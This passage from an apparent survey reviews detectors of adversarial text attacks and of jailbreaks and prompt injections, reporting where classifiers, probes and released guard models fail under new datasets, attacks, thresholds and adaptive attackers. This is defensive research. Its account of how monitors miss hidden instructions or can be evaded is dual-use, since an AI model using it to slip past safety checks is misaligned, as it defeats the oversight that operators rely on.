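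Mosca and colleagues trained the detector on 1,500 normal film reviews and 1,500 altered by PWWS, an attack that replaces words with synonyms from WordNet. The attack targeted DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Six kinds of learning algorithm gave F1 scores between 0.904 and 0.924, so the choice of algorithm mattered little. The method is slow on long texts because the classifier has to run once for every word.

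### New victims, new datasets and new attacks

The researchers then tested the detector, and a second one trained on news items, in new settings without retraining either. The table shows the true positive rate in brackets. LSTM and CNN are older, simpler networks than BERT. IGA searches for synonym combinations by mutating and selecting texts. BAE, like BERT-Attack, uses BERT to generate the new words.

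| What changed | Tested on | F1, trained on long film reviews | F1, trained on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Training setting | 0.921 (94.2%) | 0.936 (94.8%) |
| Victim | BERT | 0.924 (92.5%) | 0.925 (93.0%) |
| Victim | LSTM | 0.841 (86.8%) | 0.940 (94.2%) |
| Victim | CNN | 0.843 (90.0%) | 0.911 (91.2%) |
| Dataset | News / long film reviews | 0.931 (96.1%) | 0.914 (93.0%) |
| Dataset | Short film reviews | 0.741 (85.1%) | 0.758 (78.5%) |
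| Attack | TextFooler | 0.942 (97.3%) | 0.957 (97.3%) |
| Attack | IGA | 0.885 (95.5%) | 0.867 (93.6%) |
| Attack | BAE | 0.880 (96.3%) | 0.864 (94.5%) |

The detector trained on news performed almost as well on new victim models. The one trained on film reviews lost about eight points on the two simpler networks and none on BERT.

**New attacks** did not lower the detection rate by much in any test, and usually raised it. F1 fell on IGA and BAE because the detectors flagged more normal texts. Mosca and colleagues average the F1 for attacked texts with the F1 for normal ones, and on a balanced test set the false positive rate can be calculated from that average and the true positive rate. For the film-review detector, it is about 10% in the training setting and 20% in the BAE test, although the detector and the type of review were the same in both. The most likely reason is that the normal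 texts in each test were the originals that the attack had successfully altered, and BAE may succeed mainly on reviews that the classifier already classified with low confidence.

**New datasets** gave the worst results, but only when the reviews were short. Moving between news and long film reviews lowered F1 by at most about two points, although the topics and labels are entirely different. On short film reviews, which average about 20 words, F1 fell to between 0.74 and 0.76. When the attack changed as well, F1 fell further, to 0.685 for the film-review detector on BAE.

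Mosca and colleagues explain that a short review may contain only a few words that matter to the prediction. In "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness", hiding "triumph" might change the predicted label even though nobody has tampered with the text. The detector responds to heavy reliance on single words, which is usually a sign of an attack in long reviews but is common in short ones even without an attack.

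The drop in performance therefore comes mostly from false alarms. By the same calculation, the film-review detector wrongly flagged about 36% of the normal short reviews. In the earlier example of 1,000 attacks among 1,000,000 inputs, it would raise about 360,000 false alarms and 850 correct alarms.

Training on short reviews doesn't solve the problem. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) trained WDR detectors on short film reviews for four victim classifiers and tested them on the same kind of review. Accuracy ranged from 55.5% to 77.1%, compared with 92.3–94.0% for detectors trained and tested on news. The WDR feature itself carries less information about attacks when the text is short.

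Changing the threshold can't fix this either, because it reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. In the original film-review setting, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.15 raised the detection rate from 95.2% to 98.4% and the false positive rate from 10.5% to 17.7%. F1 fell by only two points on the balanced test set. But if one input in 1,000 were an attack, the lower threshold would catch 32 more attacks per million inputs and add about 72,000 false alarms.

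### Measuring how the embedding moves

Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, look inside the classifier instead of at its final scores. GPS uses the gradient to rank the words by their influence on the prediction, then hides each of the top 20 in turn. Each time, it measures how far the embedding of the whole text moves:

s = 1 − (e · e′) / (‖e‖ ‖e′‖)

The embedding of the full text is e, and e′ is the embedding with one word hidden. The distance s is zero if e and e′ point in the same direction. A small neural network takes the distances and influence scores in word order and classifies the text as an attack or not. Building GPS requires labelled attacks and access to the classifier's internals.

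The average distance was 0.028 for attacked texts and 0.014 for normal ones. Tuck and Verma attribute this difference to the altered words, but hiding randomly chosen words gave almost the same ratio, 0.026 to 0.013, so the instability seems to be a property of the attacked text as a whole. Hiding influential words rather than random ones still improved detection in nearly every setting.

Tuck and Verma compared GPS with two earlier detectors. *TextShield* calculates each word's influence on the prediction in four ways, runs a small network on each set of results and combines the four outputs. Sharp nudges a text's embeddings in the direction that raises the classifier's loss fastest, and flags the text if the loss rises by more than a fixed threshold. When training and test conditions matched, average accuracy over 18 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier was 88.5% for GPS, 84.2%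 for TextShield and 85.7% for Sharp.

The next table gives the transfer test results, with F1 in the training setting followed by F1 in the new setting. DeepWordBug edits characters, while TextFooler and BERT-Attack substitute words. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are the encoders, the language models on which the victim classifiers are built.

| Trained on → tested on | GPS | TextShield | Sharp |
|---|---|---|---|
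| Yelp → long film reviews | 0.883 / 0.878 | 0.838 / 0.806 | 0.913 / 0.755 |
| Long film reviews → Yelp | 0.902 / 0.855 | 0.822 / 0.848 | 0.886 / 0.765 |
| TextFooler → DeepWordBug | 0.904 / 0.915 | 0.841 / 0.799 | 0.829 / 0.836 |
| DeepWordBug → TextFooler | 0.943 / 0.875 | 0.831 / 0.816 | 0.835 / 0.829 |
| TextFooler → BERT-Attack | 0.904 / 0.839 | 0.841 / 0.794 | 0.829 / 0.839 |
| BERT-Attack → TextFooler | 0.844 / 0.875 | 0.807 / 0.855 | 0.839 / 0.829 |
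| DeepWordBug → BERT-Attack | 0.943 / 0.649 | 0.831 / 0.729 | 0.835 / 0.839 |
| BERT-Attack → DeepWordBug | 0.844 / 0.862 | 0.807 / 0.815 | 0.839 / 0.836 |
| RoBERTa → DeBERTa | 0.886 / 0.827 | 0.835 / 0.822 | 0.835 / 0.758 |
| DeBERTa → RoBERTa | 0.852 / 0.880 | 0.813 / 0.798 | 0.841 / 0.774 |

Some attacks are harder to detect than others even for a detector trained on them, so a drop in score on a new attack can overstate the effect of having trained on a different one. GPS trained on TextFooler scored 0.904 on TextFooler and 0.839 on BERT-Attack, but GPS trained on BERT-Attack itself scored only 0.844 on that attack. Training on the other word-substitution attack therefore lowered the BERT-Attack score by only 0.005.

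Performance fell much further when GPS was trained on character edits and tested on BERT-Attack. It scored 0.649, about 20 points below the version trained on BERT-Attack and slightly below the 0.667 that a program flagging every text would score on a balanced test set. If the false positive rate stayed near 5%, as the score of 0.943 in training roughly implies, GPS caught only about half of the BERT-Attack texts. A fall of that size barely changed the number of alarms in the earlier example, so an operator might not notice it.

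Sharp's results, by contrast, hardly depended on which attack the defender had used to set the cutoff, but its F1 dropped to about 0.76 when the dataset changed. The defender fits only this cutoff, which leaves little room to specialise in one attack. But the typical loss increase probably varies between datasets and encoders, so a cutoff chosen for one would be wrong for another. On a new dataset, GPS scored at most three points lower than when it was trained on that dataset, though both datasets consist of reviews.

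The table may understate how well TextShield can work. In its original tests, TextShield had F1 scores of 0.899–0.975 on attacks left out of training, but its highest score in the table is 0.855. Tuck and Verma found no official code, so they rebuilt the detector from its published description, and they used different victim classifiers. The original tests were also fairly easy, because the attack left out was usually similar to one kept in the training data. All four attacks substituted words, and two were versions of the same genetic search.

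### The argument from similar traces

*Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2022) argues that a supervised detector doesn't need examples of every attack. Attack programs search in different ways, but those that work at the same level produce similar texts. Character attacks leave misspellings, and word attacks leave synonyms that don't quite fit. A detector trained on one attack could therefore recognise another at the same level.

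To test this, the researchers trained BERT to judge directly whether a text was an attack. The training data came from four attacks on three film-review datasets and one dataset of sentence pairs. They also tested it on three attacks that were not in the training data. The table gives the average share of attacks detected, calculated from the paper's results for each dataset.

| Level | Attacks in training | Detected | New attack | Detected |
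|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character | DeepWordBug | 97% | TextBugger | 91% |
| Word | TextFooler, BERT-Attack | 84% | Genetic search | 78% |
| Sentence | Paraphrase network | 95% | Generated sentences | 85% |

The detector clearly recognised the new attacks, but at every level it missed a larger share of them than of known attacks. For character attacks, the share missed rose from 3% to 9%. On long film reviews, it missed 29% of the texts altered by genetic search, compared with 13% for BERT-Attack and 17% for TextFooler. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that differences between attack programs limit the detector. Their test doesn't cover new data or a new level of attack, because every dataset and all three levels appeared in training.

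The transfer results for WDR and GPS support the argument in the case of word substitution. WDR detectors trained on PWWS caught at least 93% of the texts altered by three other word attacks, as long as the reviews weren't short. GPS lost three points or less when it was trained on TextFooler and tested on BERT-Attack, or the reverse.

An attack's level also seems to be a poor measure of its similarity to other attacks. GPS trained on character edits scored 0.875 on TextFooler, which works at a different level, only three points below the version trained on TextFooler. But it failed on BERT-Attack, which works at the same level as TextFooler. One possible reason is that TextFooler tends to insert rarer words than BERT-Attack, as Hauser and colleagues found, and a rare word may disturb a model much as a misspelling does. Tuck and Verma suggest instead that detectors trained on a weak attack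 transfer poorly to a stronger one. Under either explanation, a defender can't tell from an attack's level alone whether an existing detector will catch it.

Attack programs also leave traces distinct enough to tell the programs apart. Asthana and colleagues trained a classifier to name the attack behind each text, choosing among eleven attacks and "none". It was right 66.7% of the time on average, compared with about 8% for guessing. A program can leave both shared and individual traces, and a detector trained on a single program may learn either kind. Training on several programs, as Wang and colleagues did, should make it more likely to learn the shared ones.

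Character-level and word-level attacks also differ in how many examples a detector needs. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a detector's accuracy against DeepWordBug, which misspells words, rose from 72.7% to 95.0% within the first 100 attacked texts. Against TextFooler, which substitutes words, accuracy reached only 74.6% with 100 texts and kept improving markedly up to about 4,000. Misspellings create strings that the model has rarely seen, whereas a badly chosen synonym is wrong only in its context. Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, point out that even a spell-checker can easily detect character attacks. A defender can therefore retrain on a small sample of a new kind of misspelling, but a new kind of word substitution may fool the classifier thousands of times before the defender has enough examples to retrain.

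### When the attacker can query the detector

The attacks in these transfer tests were designed to fool a classifier, not to avoid detection. Wang and colleagues also ran attacks that had to keep each altered text's score on their detector below the alarm threshold. On short film reviews, this constraint reduced the success rate from 82.3% to 8.9% for DeepWordBug, from 84.7% to 15.4% for BERT-Attack, and from 80.4% to 39.8% for TextFooler. Wang and colleagues conclude that language models are more robust than earlier attack papers claimed. But every attack that still succeeded had also evaded the detector. Across the four datasets, TextFooler still succeeded on 36–45% of texts with the same search method and source of synonyms.

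Mosca and colleagues expect that detectors like theirs could lead attackers to spread an attack's effect over many words, so that no single word stands out. Attackers can also target the operator's trust in the detector. Rusert showed that they can make detectors raise false alarms on texts that the classifier labels correctly.

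## Detectors trained to recognise jailbreaks and prompt injections

The detectors in the previous section look for signs that someone altered a text. A jailbreak or a prompt injection has no original version, so a detector has to recognise it from its wording or the request it contains. A detector can flag any prompt, including the fluent jailbreaks that certificates don't cover. It is also the easiest defence to adopt because, as Liu (2026) points out in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, it needs no change to the language model.

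### Two common designs

**A fine-tuned text classifier** is a small language model trained further on labelled prompts. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) describes a typical one. The model turns a prompt into a list of numbers, h, and a final layer computes two scores, z = Wh + b, one for "benign" and one for "malicious". Training adjusts W, b and every layer of the model so that the correct label gets the higher score. The classifier takes only the prompt's text as input, so it can screen prompts for any language model.

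**A linear probe** reads the internal state of a language model as it processes the prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, Fomin took the 4,096 activations in the last layer at the end of the user's message. If h is that list, the probe computes

p(malicious) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(w·h + b)</sup>)

Training sets only the weights w and the constant b, 4,097 numbers in all, and leaves the language model unchanged. If the probe uses activations from the model that answers the prompt, they have already been computed, so the probe adds almost no computation. The operator needs access to the model's internals. Probes are attractive because activations may reflect what a prompt means, which would let a probe recognise a known attack that has been reworded.

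### Why random splits flatter both

Developers usually pool several public datasets, train on most of the prompts and test on a random remainder. Many of these datasets contain only malicious or only benign prompts. Of the 17 that Fomin tested separately, six were entirely malicious and five entirely benign. A detector can then label a prompt by recognising which dataset it came from, for example by treating anything formatted like one collection of office emails as safe. It will score almost perfectly on the remaining prompts without having learned much about attacks.

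Shared templates cause the same problem within a single dataset. Akhi built 5,441 prompts from a limited set of tasks, documents and instructions, and a DeBERTa-v3 classifier scored 100% on a random test split. About 70% of those test prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt. Akhi then withheld three attack types from training: encoded instructions, instructions split into pieces, and attacks in other languages. Accuracy fell to 75.5% on a test set where labelling every prompt malicious would score 66.0%.

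### Holding out one dataset at a time

Fomin's benchmark combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts included jailbreaks, plainly harmful requests, attempts to extract a password, injections hidden in emails and tool results, and harmless questions and emails. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, Fomin trained a probe on every dataset except one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. Fomin treated two datasets with the same system prompt as one, so there were 17 rounds.

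On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUC was 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 with whole datasets held out. This means the chance of the probe ranking a random benign prompt above a random malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the gap in AUC ranged from 0.080 to 0.165. Part of the gap may arise because the held-out AUC pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, and the same score may not mean the same thing from each probe.

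Accuracy on a single dataset also fell, even though it doesn't mix probes in this way. The table covers the six datasets that came with their own test sets. Its two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset.

| Dataset | Malicious | Accuracy, same source in training | Accuracy, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks and injections) | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
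| Qualifire (jailbreaks and role-play) | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (office emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (manipulated context) | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (direct injections) | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The probe's false positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4% on the Enron emails, which are all harmless. The rate rose because the probe had never seen these emails, even though no attack had changed.

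Results also depended heavily on the base model. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of injections planted in tool results, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none. On a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the probe detected 28.7% or 64.8%, depending on which layer it read. A good result with one base model therefore doesn't show that the same training data will work with another.

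Fomin also left whole categories of attack out of training, to separate the effect of a new kind of attack from that of a new source. For plainly harmful requests, accuracy fell from 71.1% with one dataset left out to 44.6% with the whole category left out. For jailbreaks and for injections hidden in other content, it fell by only about one percentage point, so training on other datasets of the same kind of attack had barely helped the probe with a new one.

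The held-out probes still compared well with some released products. With a stricter threshold, the Llama-3.1-8B probe flagged 3.7% of benign prompts and caught 59.5% of jailbreaks. LlamaGuard, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 3.0% and caught 28.9%. LlamaGuard did better on plainly harmful requests, catching 97.4% compared with the probe's 64.7%.

How well other probes have transferred has depended on how the new data differed. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) reports that probes trained on an English benchmark worked well on a Chinese version, though it kept the same structure. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

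### Shortcuts, and seven remedies that failed

Fomin trained another classifier to name the dataset that each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time from the raw activations and 96.6% of the time from the features of a sparse autoencoder, compared with about 14% for always naming the largest dataset. A sparse autoencoder converts activations into a much longer list of numbers, mostly zeros, in which each number ideally stands for one concept.

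Fomin then looked for features whose usefulness depends on one dataset. If w<sub>j</sub> is the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the data, and w<sub>j</sub><sup>(−i)</sup> is its weight when dataset i is missing, the feature's retention is

r<sub>j</sub> = min<sub>i</sub> w<sub>j</sub><sup>(−i)</sup> / w<sub>j</sub>

A feature whose weight drops from 2.0 to 0.06 when one dataset is missing has a retention of 0.03. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama-3.1-8B were shortcuts. The count depends on the cutoff, with 7 shortcuts at 0.3 and 28 at 0.7.

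Removing all 14 of these shortcuts changed AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim, based on controlled experiments, that probes learn trigger words and the typical phrasing of instructions instead of harmfulness. In those experiments, simple methods based on short word sequences did about as well as probes.

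Fomin tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last in the table on Gemma-3-27B.

| Remedy | Change in held-out accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Training features to hide the dataset from a second classifier | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best predict the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by the inverse of dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weighting prompts by the inverse square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
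| Balancing the attack categories | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and benign prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Setting the shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

The problem seems to be hard partly because some of the information that identifies a dataset also helps identify attacks, so removing it removes some of what helps detect attacks. The second remedy, removing the 16 directions, raised accuracy on one dataset of email injections by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. Fomin didn't tune the remedies exhaustively and didn't test invariant risk minimisation, discussed earlier as a remedy for misleading features.

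Better data may achieve more than corrections to the training method. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, built 38,675 pairs of webpages in which one page contains an injection and the other is the same page without it. Topic, layout and source are the same within a pair, so they can't give away the label. The researchers trained a small detector with the usual classification loss plus the term

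λ log(1 + e<sup>m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻)</sup>)

where f is the detector's score, x⁺ the attacked page and x⁻ the clean one. The term shrinks as the attacked page's score rises above the clean page's, with m setting the desired margin and λ the weight of the term. On HTML pages, the detector reached an F1 of 0.983 with a false positive rate of 1.35%. GPT-6 Astra, a far larger model that the researchers prompted to do the same job, reached 0.916 with 14.3%. But the small detector had trained on pages from the same collection as the test pages, so the comparison doesn't show how it would do on a new source.

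### Text classifiers and the form of the input

In the repeated runs, Akhi's classifier missed only attacks of types withheld from training. It caught 88.1% of the split instructions but only 18.2% of the encoded ones. Adding 24 examples of these two types to the training data raised accuracy from 66.7% to 96.5% on a test set of ordinary prompts and the remaining attacks of both types.

The 24 extra examples also made the classifier flag most harmless encoded prompts. Akhi wrote new encoded prompts, half malicious and half harmless, using encodings that were not in the dataset. With the extra examples, detection of the malicious prompts rose from 23.3% to 96.0%, but the false positive rate on the harmless ones rose from 8.0% to 90.7%. The training data contained no harmless encoded text, so the classifier had learned to treat encoding itself as an attack. An operator who adds examples of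 a new attack therefore also needs to add harmless texts in the same form.

Liu found a similar dependence on form in downloadable detectors. Liu tested fifteen on AgentDojo and τ-bench, two simulations in which an AI agent uses tools such as calendars or shop databases, and on BIPIA, a benchmark of injections in emails, tables and code. Each detector's threshold was set separately on each benchmark so that it flagged 1% of benign inputs. The table shows the percentage of injections that five of the detectors caught.

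| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1 | 2.1 | 52.7 |
| Sheltron | 57.2 | 20.1 | 95.2 |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7 | 82.2 | 100.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4 | 69.4 | 57.9 |
| Prismor | 4.0 | 72.2 | 15.2 |

A detector's rank on BIPIA did not predict its rank on AgentDojo. PIGuard led on BIPIA because its published training data contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The data also contains 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but only as short prompts. When Liu planted InjecAgent's instructions in τ-bench's tool outputs, PIGuard detected 52.1% of those in its training data and 55.8% of the others. Training on an attack's text gave it no advantage when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Liu found no overlap between the Horizon-Labs detector's public sources of injections and any of the benchmarks. The detector's developers had trained it on structured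 tool outputs with planted instructions, the form attacks take in AgentDojo and τ-bench.

False positives were more predictable. Detectors that often flagged harmless outputs in AgentDojo usually did so in τ-bench too, although their behaviour on ordinary prose did not predict either. At its default threshold, PIGuard gave the message "Password updated." an attack score of 1.00. It flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, which would have interrupted 59.8% of tasks because one task can involve several outputs. An operator can measure this problem before deployment, without attack examples, by running a detector on the agent's own harmless outputs.

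### When the attack changes but the threshold stays fixed

Liu's thresholds suited each benchmark, but an operator normally has to choose one in advance. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested what happens when the attacks change after the threshold is set. The study used three released text classifiers: ProtectAI-v2 and the 86-million- and 22-million-parameter versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts in a dataset of direct injections, then kept it fixed.

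Four more test sets represented different shifts. Two contained instructions hidden in emails and tables. "Harmful" instructions inserted scams or misinformation, while "hijacking" instructions changed the form of the answer, such as by demanding emoji or another language. The third set contained jailbreaks, and the fourth contained only harmless prompts with words common in attacks. Each cell gives the share of attacks missed, followed by the false positive rate.

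| Test set | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections | 54.8% / 1.0% | 53.2% / 1.0% | 83.7% / 1.0% |
| Hidden, harmful | 65.0% / 39.7% | 21.7% / 14.5% | 90.0% / 2.7% |
| Hidden, hijacking | 69.3% / 39.7% | 69.3% / 14.5% | 96.7% / 2.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% / 1.3% | 1.0% / 16.6% | 8.3% / 19.6% |
| Harmless trigger words | – / 46.0% | – / 19.2% | – / 13.0% |

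All three detectors caught most jailbreaks and missed most hijacking instructions. They also missed more than half of the direct injections, although Biswas had chosen the thresholds on that dataset.

Biswas's main claim is that the detectors, on average, gave the attacks they missed a probability of at least 0.99 of being harmless. Biswas acknowledges that the choice of threshold makes much of this inevitable. The larger Prompt Guard 2 had a threshold of 0.004, so any attack it missed scored below 0.004, which means a probability above 0.996 of being harmless.

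The usual check on such scores is calibration. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the inputs that it scores near 0.1 are attacks. Expected calibration error measures the departure from this by sorting N inputs into bins by score and computing

ECE = Σ<sub>b</sub> (n<sub>b</sub> / N) |conf<sub>b</sub> − acc<sub>b</sub>|

Bin b holds n<sub>b</sub> inputs, conf<sub>b</sub> is their average score, and acc<sub>b</sub> is the share of them that are attacks. When attacks are rare, a detector can score them badly and still have a low calibration error. On the hidden harmful instructions, the larger Prompt Guard 2 had a calibration error of 0.062, but only 60 of the 838 inputs were attacks, so a program that scored every input zero would have an error of 0.072.

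Biswas proposes computing the error on attacks alone, which gives 0.907 for the same detector. This error is one minus the attacks' average score, so the average was 0.093. It doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense, because a program that scored every input 0.072 would be perfectly calibrated on this test set yet have an error of 0.928 on attacks alone. The low average still matters to an operator who reads the scores as probabilities. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector would have caught fewer than one in five of these attacks, compared with 78% at the threshold of 0.004.

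Resetting the threshold didn't solve the problem for hidden instructions. When Biswas chose new thresholds that flagged 1% of the harmless emails and tables, ProtectAI-v2 missed 99.3% of the hijacking instructions, and the two versions of Prompt Guard 2 missed 96.0% and 100%. ProtectAI-v2's AUC on these instructions was 0.42, so it tended to score attacks below harmless documents, which changing the threshold can't correct.

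A general language model that Biswas prompted to act as a detector failed in a different way. At its fixed threshold, it missed 80.5% of the hijacking instructions, but it flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents and its AUC was 0.91. A lower threshold would therefore have caught more attacks with few extra false alarms. An operator can adjust the threshold this way only after collecting some examples of the new traffic.

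All of Biswas's hidden instructions came from BIPIA, where most of the detectors in Liu's study also did badly. The larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4% of the injections in AgentDojo, so detectors don't fail on all hidden instructions.

### When ordinary traffic changes

The threshold can also fail when the attacks stay the same. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied this in a perplexity filter and four detectors that use a language model's internal signals, including a linear probe. They ran each detector with four older models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and twelve families of published jailbreaks.

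The researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied it to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a dataset of real users' chatbot prompts. For comparison, they set thresholds on separate ToxicChat prompts. The table shows the linear probe's results, with detection rates averaged over the twelve families.

| Base model | False positives on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks detected, Dolly threshold | Attacks detected, ToxicChat threshold (5%) | Attacks detected, ToxicChat threshold (1%) |
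|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% | 18.8% |

With the Dolly threshold, the probe raised two to four times as many false alarms as intended. In the earlier example of 1,000 attacks among 1,000,000 inputs, the Llama-2 probe would raise about 198,000 false alarms instead of 50,000. A threshold set from 200 prompts is imprecise, but Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone would rarely push the false-alarm rate above about 9%. On a second collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model also exceeded 5%.

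The probe's harmless training examples included other Dolly prompts, which probably made Dolly look safer than real traffic. This resembles the way random splits inflate accuracy, except that it distorts the threshold. Setting the threshold on real traffic brought the false positive rate close to its target, but the last two columns show how many detections were lost along with the extra false alarms.

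Much of this was not visible in the AUC scores. One of the other detectors, MTK, compares a prompt's path through the model's layers with stored examples of harmless and malicious prompts. On Llama-2, its AUC for one family of jailbreaks with added suffixes was 0.942, but at the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate it caught only 11.4% of them. Most of these attacks scored just below the threshold. Lowering it slightly raised detection to 100%, while the actual false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

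Adding examples of the missed attack improved its detection on some models and reduced it on others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 stored malicious prompts with prompts built like the suffix attack. On Llama-3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of the suffix attack fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the others fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. Adding examples of one attack can therefore reduce detection of others, so an operator who does this has to retest the old attacks.

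### Attackers who adapt to the detector

In the shifts described so far, the test texts differ from the training texts, but nobody rewrote them in response to the detector's decisions. Fomin cautions that a detector that does well on whole datasets held out of training may still fail against someone who keeps trying. Chen and colleagues let an automated attacker revise its injections up to 64 times against one web-browsing agent. The attacker succeeded on 84% of 1,024 tasks with their detector in place and on 94% without it.

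## Detecting attacks without labelled attack examples

A detector trained on labelled attacks may learn traces that belong only to those attacks. An unsupervised detector avoids this because it is not trained on attack examples. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) makes the same distinction for detectors of altered images. The designer of an unsupervised detector picks a signal that an attack should disturb, measures its usual range on normal text, and flags inputs outside that range. In principle, the detector can catch an attack that nobody has seen before, but only if the attack disturbs the chosen signal.

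### Rare words and unlikely sentences

Hauser and colleagues' word counts showed that attack programs tend to replace common words with rarer ones. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020), Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues measured this for PWWS, the attack that takes synonyms from WordNet. In long film reviews, the words PWWS removed had typically occurred about 1,000 times in the classifier's training data, and the words it inserted about 80 times.

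Their detector, frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS), checks whether the prediction depends on rare words.

1. Mark every word that is rarer in the training data than a set cutoff.
2. Replace each marked word with its most frequent near-synonym, if that is more common.
3. Classify both versions and measure how far confidence in the original prediction falls.
4. Flag the text if the fall exceeds a threshold.

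In one example, the PWWS attack changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous" in a favourable review, and the classifier labelled it negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS changed both words back, and confidence in "negative" fell to 0.1%.

Mozes and colleagues set the threshold to flag at most 10% of normal validation texts. FGWS then caught 76.4% of PWWS attacks on long reviews and 65.6% on short ones. The researchers had tuned the frequency cutoff in step 1 on texts altered by a simpler synonym attack, so FGWS does use some attack examples.

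Perplexity takes context into account as well. If a language model gives each word w<sub>i</sub> in an n-word text a probability based on the words before it, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> log p(w<sub>i</sub> | earlier words) )

and the detector flags texts above a cutoff. Suppose a 20-word review has a perplexity of 50, and an attacker replaces one word with another that is 100 times less likely. If the other probabilities stay the same, perplexity rises to only 63, which may be unremarkable for a film review. Fluent attacks may not raise it at all, and the perplexity filter discussed earlier detected none of the fluent jailbreaks.

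### Distance from normal text

A classifier turns each text into a list of features before it chooses a label. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, estimate how common a text's features are among training texts with the same label. For a text with features z and predicted label k, the density is proportional to

exp( −½ (z − μ<sub>k</sub>)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sub>k</sub><sup>−1</sup> (z − μ<sub>k</sub>) )

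where μ<sub>k</sub> is the average of the training texts' features and Σ<sub>k</sub> describes how they vary around it. The detector flags texts whose density is below a threshold.

In an invented example with two uncorrelated features, positive reviews average (0, 0), and the features have variances of 4 and 0.25. A normal review at (2, 0.5) scores exp(−½(4/4 + 0.25/0.25)), or 0.37. An attacked review at (1, 1.5) scores exp(−½(1/4 + 2.25/0.25)), or 0.01. The attacked review is nearer the average in ordinary distance, 1.8 against 2.1, but scores lower because it differs more in the feature that hardly varies among normal reviews. If the features exactly follow a Gaussian distribution with these values, flagging every review that scores below 0.10 flags 10% of normal positive reviews.

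Robust density estimation (RDE), a detection method by Yoo and colleagues, uses no attacked texts. It first compresses BERT's 768 features to 100 numbers, because some combinations of the features vary so little that dividing by their variance magnifies tiny errors. It then estimates the average and variation of these numbers from the most tightly grouped training texts, so that a few odd texts don't distort the result.

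LAROUSSE, from Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, measures how central a text is without assuming a bell-shaped distribution.

1. Draw 10,000 random directions through the feature space.
2. For each direction, line up 32 training texts with the predicted label, cut the line at a random point near its middle, and record the share of texts on each side.
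3. For a new text, find which side of each cut it falls on, and average the shares recorded for those sides.

With only four cuts, a typical text might fall on sides holding 70%, 60%, 80% and 50% of the training texts, an average of 65%. An unusual text might fall on sides holding 30%, 40%, 20% and 50%, an average of 35%, and LAROUSSE flags texts with low averages.

Colombo and colleagues argue that LAROUSSE is harder to attack because its score has no gradient for an attacker to follow. This offers limited protection for text, since attacks like TextFooler search without gradients. Colombo and colleagues leave attacks aimed at LAROUSSE itself to future work.

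### Random synonyms and a vote

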